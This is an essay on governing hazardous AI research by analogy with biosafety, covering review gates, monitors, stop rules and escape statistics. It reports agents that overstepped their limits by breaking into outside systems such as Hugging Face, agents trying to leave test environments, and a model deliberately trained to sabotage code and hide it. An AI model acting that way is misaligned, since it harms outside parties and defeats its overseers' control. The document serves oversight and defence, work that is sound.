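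Biosafety's reporting rules carry over well to AI research. NIH currently requires institutions to report significant accidents and violations within 30 days. They must report immediately if a worker has clearly been exposed at containment level 2, or may have been exposed at level 3 or 4, so near misses count at the higher levels. In AI research, a near miss would be an agent that reached an outside system without doing damage, or a dangerous model left for a weekend on a server that too many people could use.

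Under the draft policy, universities would handle most minor incidents themselves, such as a bite from a laboratory animal at level 1 or 2, and send NIH only the more serious ones. They would have to post every report on a public website. ABSA International had argued in March that reporting minimal-risk exposures to NIH was burdensome and might add little. The same division would suit AI research, with one exception. A laboratory that finds a new way out of a sandbox should tell other evaluators first and publish the details after they have fixed the weakness, because the report might help somebody else's agent escape.

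### Lists of hazards

Biologists can agree on a core list of dangerous agents because those agents' dangers are well known and change slowly. Marburg virus will be as deadly next year as it is now. AI reviewers have no such list, and a list of models would soon be out of date.

A list of effects would last longer. The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy describe what an altered biological agent can do, and an AI version could name skills such as finding unknown software flaws, helping a novice make a biological weapon, or evading monitoring. Whoever writes the list would still have to decide how much of each skill is too much, and compare that level with what people can already get. A checklist would help reviewers recognise obvious cases quickly, leaving more time for the rest. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend combining checklists with case-by-case judgement for AI regulation, although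 they warn that judging risk is very difficult when even experts cannot predict what a system will be able to do.

The pace of AI also affects how long a review can take. The government's new review body has 90 days to review each biological project. Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only a few months, so a 90-day review could take up much of the period when a finding about a closed model is most useful.

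### Biosecurity data levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying graded containment to AI by dividing biological data into five biosecurity data levels, according to what an AI model could learn from the data. Despite the similar name, these levels do not correspond to the laboratory biosafety levels.

| Data level | What a model could learn | Proposed controls |
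|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biological data | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, records of use, download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range and survival in the environment, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity, hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
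| 3 | How viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease and evade immunity or treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes viruses from likely pandemic families worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance and the strictest monitoring, inside a secure research environment |

In a secure research environment, researchers run their code where the data is held and can take away only checked results. For the most hazardous data, the operator would also bar them from taking the weights of a model trained there, since the weights could reveal some of what the data showed.

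Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to cover all scientists, regardless of funding. Their other principles respond to complaints about existing research oversight. Rules should be clear enough to leave little to local opinion, and a neutral body should enforce them. Researchers should get a decision by a guaranteed date and be able to appeal it. The proposal would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, when quick sharing could save lives.

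The scheme covers only new data, so it would not have prevented the experiments with Evo 2, which used viral genomes that were already public. A developer can achieve little alone when the data are public. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier case in which one academic group left the same kind of viruses out of an open model's training data, and other scientists fine-tuned the model on them within weeks.

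The boundaries between the levels are also uncertain. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model learns dangerous traits mainly from experiments that measure those traits, but some models already predict a virus's fitness from genetic sequences alone. If larger models can do this reliably, level 1 sequences might need much tighter control, which would affect far more ordinary research. The proposal rightly presents the levels as hypotheses to test.

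Restricting access to data works best where the data are expensive to produce and few people have them, as with new measurements of dangerous viruses. It would do much less to limit hacking skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking when security material was left out of its training data, and nobody could restrict access to ordinary programming data without severely damaging the software industry.

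### Benefits to defence

Virologists often have to justify their experiments by benefits that may take years to arrive. AI researchers can sometimes show a benefit much sooner, as Amazon did with its uplift trial and OpenAI did with its worst-case fine-tune of gpt-oss. A reviewer can therefore ask an AI team which decision the result will inform and expect a more definite answer than a virologist could usually give.

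This advantage does not extend to all hazardous AI research. AI model organisms stand in for future AI systems, much as ferrets stood in for people in the H5N1 studies. Critics of those studies could question whether the laboratory mutations would ever arise in nature, and critics of model organisms similarly ask whether deception that researchers trained into a model would ever arise without such training.

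Defenders can also respond faster to some AI findings. A developer can repair a software flaw and send the fix to millions of computers, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. But this advantage applies mainly to hacking, because defenders still need a vaccine if a project shows that a model can help somebody make a pathogen.

### Who pays

The United States enforces its biosafety rules mainly through federal grants. A university that ignores the rules can lose the funding for its laboratories. The most capable AI models belong to companies that do not depend on research grants, so this method of enforcement would not work where the hazard is greatest. Grant conditions could still reach academic AI safety research, most of which uses weaker models.

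The Select Agent Program is a better precedent for companies, since anyone who possesses a select agent must register. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest it as a model for licensing the development of high-risk AI. They expect governments to have more trouble hiring AI experts than biologists. Inspectors who could not follow the research would have to take the company's word for what a model can do.

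Regulation of this kind also burdens researchers. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite, more than 20% of select-agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on required security upgrades. A large AI company could easily handle such burdens, but a small safety group might give up the work, which would leave more of the research on dangerous models to the companies that make them.

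## Review inside a laboratory, from proposal to deletion

The most capable models belong to companies, so company staff will review most of the research on them. One approval at the start is not enough, because the hazard changes as a project goes on. A project may be a document in January, a model file in February, and by March an agent that runs a thousand times a day.

The proposed review sequence has seven gates, at the points where the hazard usually changes: proposal, training, first run, scaling up, storage, sharing and deletion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each do some of this, but their safety frameworks do not cover all seven steps for a research model.

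For a low-hazard project, the team's leader can decide at every gate and file a short record for others to spot-check. A moderate project needs approval from a reviewer outside the team, and a security engineer has to test the isolation. A high-hazard project should go to a panel that can reject it and that includes someone from outside the company. The panel should first ask whether the team could lower the hazard to moderate by disconnecting the project.

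| Gate | Evidence the reviewer needs | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Answers to the five questions, and the decision the result will inform | One-page record | Reasons why a smaller or free model won't do | The same, plus a written case against the project |
| Training | Results from a smaller model, the training data, a stopping point | No further approval | Approval for each base model | Approval for each training run |
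| First run | A tested stop control, a list of everything the agent can reach | Ordinary sandbox and a log | Sealed network and automatic monitoring | A person watching live, and only targets who have agreed |
| Scaling up | Clean runs of the same model in the same setting | None beyond the log | About 300 clean runs | More clean runs, then small batches with a pause after each |
| Storage | A list of every copy of the weights, data and agent | Normal company security | Named people, temporary access, two-person approval | The same, with an outside check of the access records |
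| Sharing | A separate rating for each thing the team wants to share | Open release | Access on the company's own machines | Findings only, unless the panel agrees to more |
| Deletion | A date and the list of copies | Optional | Date fixed before training | The same, and a second person confirms the deletion |

### An invented project at the proposal and training gates

Suppose a company has built a monitor that reads the work of its AI programming agents and raises an alarm when one seems to be sabotaging a user's code. The company won't rely on the monitor if it misses more than 5% of sabotage attempts, so a team of six proposes to test it. They would train the company's strongest unreleased model to sabotage code and then give it 3,000 programming tasks.

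The project involves disposition training on a model with no freely available equivalent, so its rating is at least moderate. The team also plans to let the agents download tools from a shared internal store, which the reviewer counts as network access, so the rating rises to high. The team then gives each run its own copy of the store on a disconnected network, and the rating falls to moderate.

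The reviewer also asks what the team could learn from a smaller model. They agree to start with a downloadable 8-billion-parameter model, which has a low hazard rating. Its sabotage is clumsy, but the monitor still misses 9 of the first 60 attempts (15%). There is no point in making a more skilled saboteur until the monitor can catch a clumsy one, so the team spends three weeks improving the monitor. During that time, the company doesn't have to store a dangerous model when it could not yet learn much from it.

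OpenAI took a similar approach on a much larger scale after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company said it would keep its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated at smaller scale. It wanted to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked before going on.

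The invented project reaches the training gate when the improved monitor catches all 60 attempts in a new set. The team only needs a model that attempts sabotage often enough to test the monitor, so it agrees to stop training once the model does so in 30% of tasks. The training produces 12 saved versions. The team tests them all, keeps two and deletes the other ten the same day.

A long training run may need approval more than once. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. A panel could apply the same idea to high-hazard research by requiring new approval whenever the model passes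 an agreed score.

### The first run and the stop rule

Before an agent runs, the reviewer needs to know what it can access, whether the tasks have a legitimate solution, and whether the stop control works. In the invented project, the security engineer plants a harmless violation to check that the alarm sounds. Nobody yet knows how good the monitor being tested is, so the team uses a separate one to guard the experiment. A person watches the whole first run before the team does ten more.

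OpenAI's August account describes a form of live monitoring in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

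Those limits could give an agent an hour, or 720 actions at 12 a minute. OpenAI has since become faster at stopping its models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from November, the company trains models without an internet connection and halts the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, which leaves time for about seven more actions at the same speed. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the instruction, so half an hour of discussion beforehand would cancel out most of the improvement.

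The team should therefore write its stop rule before the first run. Company safety policies often contain similar rules on a larger scale, such as the commitments in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before the safeguards are ready. A project's rule can be simpler. In the invented project, any attempt to leave the test environment stops every run, the person on duty can act without asking anyone, and only the reviewer can approve a restart.

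### Scaling up and the rule of three

To approve thousands of runs, the reviewer needs some idea of how often an agent will try to leave the test environment. As in the estimate for AISI's runs, if each run independently has a chance *p* of an attempt, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, find the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

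(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ten clean runs bound the rate at only about 30% (26% by the exact formula). A bound of 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

The true rate may be far below 1%, or even zero. But a reviewer planning for a bad case should multiply the 1% bound by the number of runs, so 3,000 runs could include 30 attempts to get out. The reviewer asks why the team needs so many runs. The team wants to test the monitor on five kinds of sabotage. By the rule of three, 60 attempts of one kind without a miss would bound the miss rate at 5%, so the team needs 300 attempts across the five kinds. The model attempts sabotage in 30% of tasks, so 1,000 runs should be enough.

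That reduces the bad case to ten attempts to get out. These would probably just set off ten alarms on a disconnected network, but could be ten attacks on strangers if the network were connected to the internet. To bring the expected number down to one, the team would need a bound of 0.1%, which takes 3,000 clean runs, three times as many as the experiment itself. Reducing the danger by isolating the network usually takes less work than doing enough runs to make isolation unnecessary.

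The 300 clean runs take only ten hours if each lasts 40 minutes and the team can run 20 at once. In the invented project, on run 212, the agent tries to read another run's files. The team stops everything, finds and corrects a mistake in the file permissions, and starts counting again from zero. This time all 300 runs are clean.

The reviewer should see the counts from abandoned series of runs as well as from the successful one. If the true failure rate is 1%, a series of 300 runs has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. A team that tries five such series, making an ineffective repair after each failed one, has about a 22% chance of getting at least one series with no failures.

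The team then trains the model for another day to hide its sabotage better, so the bound no longer applies. The rate *p* is specific to one combination of model, instructions, tools and tasks, and the new version hasn't been tested. More training could raise or lower the rate, just as some newer models have behaved better than their predecessors in simulations and others worse. The new version therefore needs its own 300 runs, which will take another ten hours.

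Two other problems can make the bound too optimistic. If the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the task largely determines what the agent does, the evidence is closer to 30 independent runs and a bound of 10%. And if the monitor detects only 80% of escape attempts, the team needs 375 runs without an alarm to support a 1% bound.

### Storage, sharing and deletion

By now the team has two saved versions of a model that sabotages code and hides the sabotage. Before anyone stores them, the reviewer needs a list of every copy and of everyone who can open one. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to remove standing high-level access to model weights. Staff would instead get temporary access with the fewest permissions they needed, after giving a reason and getting another employee's approval. It also planned to use fake weights to detect intruders. These controls are sensible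 for a moderate-hazard research model. In the invented project, four of the six researchers can request access, for eight hours at a time.

Insiders deserve particular attention because they may be the only people who know the model exists. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy so that its security standard for more dangerous models no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has moved toward more protection against insiders. For models with dangerous biological or hacking skills, it recommends a security level that may include insider-risk teams, background checks and round-the-clock incident response.

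Each product needs its own decision about sharing. Another company wants to test its own monitor on the invented team's saboteur and asks for a copy. The team can publish its findings and release the small organism, which adds nothing to what people can already download. It should not send the large one, because the reviewer would have to rely on the other company's security. The other company can instead run its monitor on the team's machines and take away the scores.

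The team set a deletion date before training, 90 days after the last run. On that day it deletes both versions, a backup and three temporary copies, and a colleague searches the company's storage for files with the same digital fingerprint. The training data and code remain, and anyone with access to the base model could use them to remake the saboteur in two days, so the reviewer has to rate them separately. Other people may want them kept to check the result, but for most purposes the small organism will do. If the team wants to keep the large one longer, it should need a new approval that considers what free models can do by then.

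### Outside evaluators' access

A reviewer from outside the company can't judge a model from a description alone. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal information |
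| 2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial information |
| 3 | Examine all its internal activity and fine-tune it | Comprehensive information |

They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. The same reasoning applies to a research panel. If a team says that fine-tuning barely improved a model's hacking skill, an outsider who can only ask questions may not be able to tell whether the team trained the model badly.

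Evaluators also need time. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days, and that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three hundred short runs can fit into a week, but there may be no time to repeat them if the developer changes the model late in that week.

Giving outside evaluators deeper access creates hazards, and their elicitation fine-tunes should go through the same gates as employees' do. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack, and an honest one could leak how to get past its filters. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks by letting evaluators work through a controlled interface without handing over the weights, and by borrowing practices from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised document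 rooms. That seems right, although these arrangements take up security staff time that the company's own projects also need.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that are meant to hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. Current practice falls well short of the highest level. The paper concludes that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a process in which companies' own teams assess capabilities and safeguards, and third parties contribute "where appropriate".

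### What the companies' frameworks cover

The three companies' frameworks mostly concern models the companies put to use. They contain much less about models that exist only for an experiment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports cover every publicly deployed model, but they cover an internally deployed one only if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Any such new model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included. A model organism that a few researchers test in a sandbox probably falls outside the reports, even if they made it from a leading model, as with Hacker-Opus.

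The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a report is adequate and whether development can go ahead. Outside review is required only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can largely automate AI research or greatly speed it up, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for it. The reviewers receive the report around the time the board does and have 30 days to comment. The company can go ahead without waiting for their comments, though these may improve its next decision.

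Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further, though it does not commit to following them unilaterally. Once AI can automate research, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody has trained its models to have dangerous goals, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A company that makes model organisms has deliberately trained bad goals into them, so for those models it would have to rely on the second argument. Under the policy, Anthropic also plans to have AI search development records for training that conflicts with its published principles. The search will flag model organisms because they are deliberately trained that way. Unless the company keeps a register of approved ones, staff may get used to ignoring the flags.

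OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches the level the company calls Critical. Below that level, safeguards are required only for deployment. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company first designated a model as Critical on 1 September 2026, more than seven weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The requirement for safeguards during development, which was the rule most relevant to the attack, therefore had not yet applied to any model when the attack happened.

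OpenAI has since extended its controls to research. In August it admitted that it had not previously monitored all its training and test runs that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools of models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has separate sections on research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite could also address an older complaint from a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the 2025 version was a weak commitment because it said too little about how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

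Google DeepMind's framework is the most explicit about what it does not cover. If a model has dangerous biological or hacking skills, the company must reduce the risk of misuse before releasing it, but not before using it internally or developing it further. For misalignment and automated research, the requirement extends to "high-risk internal deployment", but not to further development. The requirement to secure model weights applies at every stage. The framework treats background checks and access restrictions as enough to prevent misuse by staff.

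This distinction has some justification, because a model that only twenty employees can use offers few opportunities for misuse. The justification is weaker for agents, which can attack outsiders before any release. The framework also leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. One outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the framework's governance section thin and criticised its reliance on internal judgement.

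Companies may well have stricter internal rules that they don't publish, but the incidents of 2026 give outsiders reason to doubt that they do. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a September briefing where Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that models inside the laboratories have not necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this was potentially a factor in some of the incidents, but didn't name any.

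The companies' statements largely support him. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the company had reduced the safeguards on the models involved in the Hugging Face attack so that it could test their hacking skills fully. Anthropic said its models lacked the monitoring and filters of the public versions when they broke into three companies. The missing monitoring is the more serious omission. Evaluators have a reason to switch off filters that would hide a model's skill, but there is rarely a good reason to do without a monitor that only watches and stops the run after a breach, because it would leave most of the measurement intact.

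### How review fails

Frameworks that depend on the word "deployment" make it easy to mislabel a project. A team that calls its model a research prototype may avoid a review that the same weights would receive if they were called an internal tool. "Evaluation" is another convenient label, as AISI's July tests showed. It helps if someone outside the team records what the project changes and what it leaves behind, since the team may sincerely believe it is only measuring something.

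Teams can also split a project to stay under a threshold. If a company reviews only experiments with more than 500 runs, the sabotage team could register its 1,000 runs as four projects of 250. Splitting can also happen innocently, when one group prepares training data, another builds an agent's tools and a third trains the model, and each part gets a low rating. Reviewers should therefore add up the runs that share a model and rate what the parts would produce if combined.

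Even a correctly labelled project can get a poor review if the reviewer answers to the head of research, who wants the results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers internal audit as one remedy, and notes that models can cause harm before release, through misuse by staff, theft or their own actions. In other industries, internal auditors usually report to the board, which gives them some protection from the managers they examine. Anthropic's rules for its external reviewers are a useful model for choosing a panel's outside member. The reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can have no close personal relationships with anyone there. The organisation also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income.

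Approvals can also outlast the facts that justified them, as when AISI kept allowing open internet access after its models had improved. A review date helps, but a company can postpone it. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months. It argued that rushing makes tests worse, which is fair. But a company can train several new models in six months, so an approval should lapse on a fixed date or when the model changes, whichever comes first.

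The number of experiments may become the hardest problem. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research, and the company already has AI agents working as alignment researchers. Experiments on small open models usually rate low, and running them is a good use of agents. But if 100 agents each propose three experiments a day, and a person needs ten minutes to read each proposal, reading a day's proposals takes 50 hours. That is full-time work for more than six people, not counting the time needed to review results.

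Reading a small sample of experiments can leave many problems undetected. If a reviewer reads 60 of 3,000 experiments at random and finds nothing wrong, up to 5% of them, or 150 experiments, could still have problems by the rule of three. Reading 300 and finding nothing wrong would reduce that limit to about 30.

A company can instead approve a whole class of experiments and have its computer systems enforce the limits, which depends much less on anyone reading every proposal. For example, agents might be allowed to train any of ten small models on a sealed network within a fixed computing budget, while anything else needs a person's approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends tools that detect agents misusing computing power, such as by starting unauthorised training runs.

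AI could also do some of the reading. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. But Clymer and colleagues argue that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. According to Gioino, Chan called the AI tools that investigators used on the records of misbehaving agents "super, super unreliable". For now, it seems reasonable to let AI move suspicious proposals to the front of the queue but not approve anything above low hazard.

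The company also has to decide what happens to proposals that nobody has read. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a plan for compulsory government testing in the United States because developers could release a model if the testers missed their deadline, so the requirement would restrain developers only as far as the agency could keep up. A laboratory that treated silence as approval would have the same problem. An unread proposal for a moderate or high-hazard experiment should wait, even if that leaves the agents that wrote it idle.

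## Conditions set by funders, publishers and governments

A company can drop its own gates when they become inconvenient, but funders, publishers and governments can set conditions that a research team cannot waive. They have influence at different times. A funder has the most influence before it pays, a publisher usually sees the project only when the work is finished, and a court tends to act after something has gone wrong.

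### What a funder can require

A funder can set conditions at application, in the award agreement, at each milestone and before publication, but its influence falls as it pays out the grant. Suppose a funder promises a team £400,000 in four equal instalments, one at the start of each quarter, and the team produces a dangerous model in the third quarter. The funder can then withhold only £100,000, which may matter little to the team compared with a paper that could make its reputation. The important conditions therefore belong in the award agreement, which the team signs before it receives any money or produces the model.

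The following conditions would suit the three hazard levels:

| Stage | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Short answers to the five questions | The same, plus the name of a reviewer outside the team | The same, plus a hazard review by someone the funder chooses |
| Award | Ordinary terms | A list of permitted base models, a storage plan and a deletion date | No money until an outsider has inspected the containment |
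| Milestone | Ordinary progress report | A new hazard rating before each instalment | The funder's approval before each new training run or batch of agent runs |
| Publication | The team decides | A separate rating for each product, and notice to the funder | Findings only, unless the funder's reviewer agrees to more |

If the rating rises during the project, the team should stop until the funder agrees to the conditions for the higher level.

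The funder should also pay for the security it demands, or a small group will have to choose between buying a sealed server and hiring another researcher. It should make the last payment conditional on proof of deletion rather than on a striking result, which would give the team a reason to make its model more dangerous.

### What AI safety funders ask now

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, issued *A Call for AI Safety Research* under its former name, Open Philanthropy. The call has eligibility criteria for each research area, and applicants start with an expression of interest. According to the grant-listing site Granted AI, the expression of interest is 300 words long and gets a response within two weeks, and a decision on a full proposal takes about two months more. Applicants can name the base model and list what the team will keep in 300 words, but they can't fit in a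 risk assessment.

The UK's AI Security Institute could add a hazard condition to its existing grant terms. Under its *Example of DSIT AISI Grant Funding Agreement*, the institute pays nothing until certain pre-conditions are met, unless it waives them in writing. The pre-condition in the example is Treasury approval, and an outside inspection of the team's containment could be another. The agreement also ties each instalment to deliverables. The institute says recipients of its Challenge Fund must also report progress and attend regular meetings, which would give staff a chance to ask whether the hazard had changed.

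AISI also supports the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* sets awards at £50,000 to £1 million, paid to a host organisation. At those sizes, the fund could pay for between 15 and 300 projects. The host organisation could share responsibility for security. If the fund's backers agreed on one hazard condition, applicants could not avoid it by applying to another backer.

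The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money largely from the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, relies on recommenders to compare applications and advise its donors. A recommender who asked about a project's hazards could therefore influence a grant even if the fund had no formal rule about them.

The Center for AI Safety sets a more specific restriction on the free computing time it offers researchers, excluding work that improves safety only by improving general capability. This turns the balance that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend into a condition, and it likewise allows most work on model organisms.

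These published requirements concern eligibility, money, progress or general capability. None of them restricts hazardous products, so a grantee could meet them all and still publish a dangerous fine-tuned model. A funder may add stricter clauses to an individual agreement, so a reviewer should ask for the signed terms.

In biology, GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* similarly recommends that grant-makers, insurers and investors consider biosafety standards before they commit money. Insurers would be a useful addition for AI research, since they have a financial reason to check whether a sandbox is sealed.

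### How well reviewers agree

Funders can match conditions to projects only if their reviewers can judge proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experienced AI safety researchers agree on which proposals are better, and whether AI models can predict the researchers' choices.

The team began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each set, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

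Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Only the judgements a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion did clearly better than chance, at 68%.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the choices. The other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

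The 77% figure overstates how well human reviewers do, because it covers only pairs in which someone saw a large difference. Funding panels have the most trouble with borderline proposals, for which the 53% figure is probably a better guide. One researcher also supplied about 40% of the benchmark's preferred answers.

Researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal, as a commenter on the *TASTE* forum post calculated. This was not ideal for careful judgement, and a panel with a whole afternoon for one proposal might do better. But recordings of the discussions suggest that more time would solve only part of the problem. Misreading caused 17% of the disagreements, while 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from the weight that researchers gave to importance, novelty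 and practicality.

These results are a good reason not to let a model do the first sorting, even for a funder with thousands of applications. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' judgments, in some cases moving their stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

### Judging value and judging hazard

TASTE measured judgements of value. Its rubric covered the research question, the approach and the idea's overall quality, but not how dangerous the finished product would be, even though model organisms were one of the research areas.

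Reviewers may agree more about hazard, because much of the evidence is factual. A team can say whether it will save new weights and whether its agent will have internet access. Comparing the hazard with the baseline is harder because it requires forecasting what the model will be able to do, and different forecasts were a common cause of disagreement in TASTE.

A funder could test its reviewers by having two of them rate the same hundred old proposals, but the overall rate of agreement would be misleading. Suppose each reviewer hands out ratings at random, calling 90% of proposals low, 8% moderate and 2% high. The chance that they agree on a proposal is:

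0.90² + 0.08² + 0.02² ≈ 0.82

The two reviewers would agree 82% of the time without reading the proposals. But if each rates 2% of proposals high at random, the chance that both rate a given proposal high is 0.02², or one in 2,500. The funder should therefore check how often one reviewer also gives a high rating to a proposal that the other rated high, and include enough hazardous proposals in the test to measure this.

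It also helps for different people to judge value and hazard, and for the hazard rating to come first. A plan to train a company's best model to deceive people is no less dangerous for being brilliant, but a reviewer who is excited about the result may underrate the danger. The funder can weigh the work's value afterwards, when deciding whether the remaining hazard is worth accepting. If a proposal is both valuable and hazardous, the funder can ask for a safer design before deciding.

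### What to publish

Researchers have four main choices when they publish, and can make a different one for each product:

- **Full release.** Anyone can check the work and build on it. This suits small model organisms and most ordinary benchmarks.
- **Withheld weights or data.** Readers get the findings and much of the method. This works only if the missing part is hard to recreate, which it was not for Lukosiute's coding agent and the viral genomes.
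- **Access for vetted researchers.** Named outsiders can check or use the product, preferably on the original team's machines. Somebody has to vet them and watch for leaks.
- **A summary only.** This is appropriate for something like the list of toxic molecules, but readers have to take more of the conclusion on trust.

Conferences have some influence over the choice. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, has used a checklist that asks authors what safeguards they have for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. But by then the model already exists, and authors have often put the paper online before review.

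A recent safety test shows how vetted access and publication can work together. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of an OpenAI model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio published the report on 2 December, 15 days after the model's public release, when the weakness was no longer of much use to an attacker.

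Test results can be safe to publish even if the test environment is not. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests run with the models' hacking safeguards disabled on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The scores can't be used to break into a computer, but a developer could use the simulated network to train a model to hack, so the network needs its own hazard rating.

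Researchers may restrict access for reasons other than hazard. Baig and colleagues share TASTE, a benchmark of opinions about research proposals, with safety researchers who fill in a form. The benchmark poses little danger, but the restriction is probably justified because a benchmark loses its value if models train on the answers.

### The case for open evidence

Withholding also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether research is sound. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, thinks the field needs much more public evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. Before outsiders can audit compliance with a standard, somebody has to find out what the companies do now and how well it works.

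She expects three benefits from publishing that evidence. Companies could copy and test one another's safety methods, which for social and legal reasons they rarely share in private. Scientists with no stake in a company's success could join the debate about standards, and would probably weigh speed against safety differently. People could also see which evaluators do careful work and which are too friendly to the companies they assess.

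Cotra accepts limits on disclosure. METR published an appendix on its methods in the Hugging Face investigation but withheld its prompts and code, and she expects companies to redact some intellectual property. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

Her argument is about evidence on whether people might lose control of AI systems, so it mostly does not conflict with withholding dangerous products. METR could describe what 1,200 agents did without giving anyone the agents. Critics can get most of what they need from an account of how often a model organism deceived its testers, what the testers tried and which runs they discarded, and that account would help an attacker very little.

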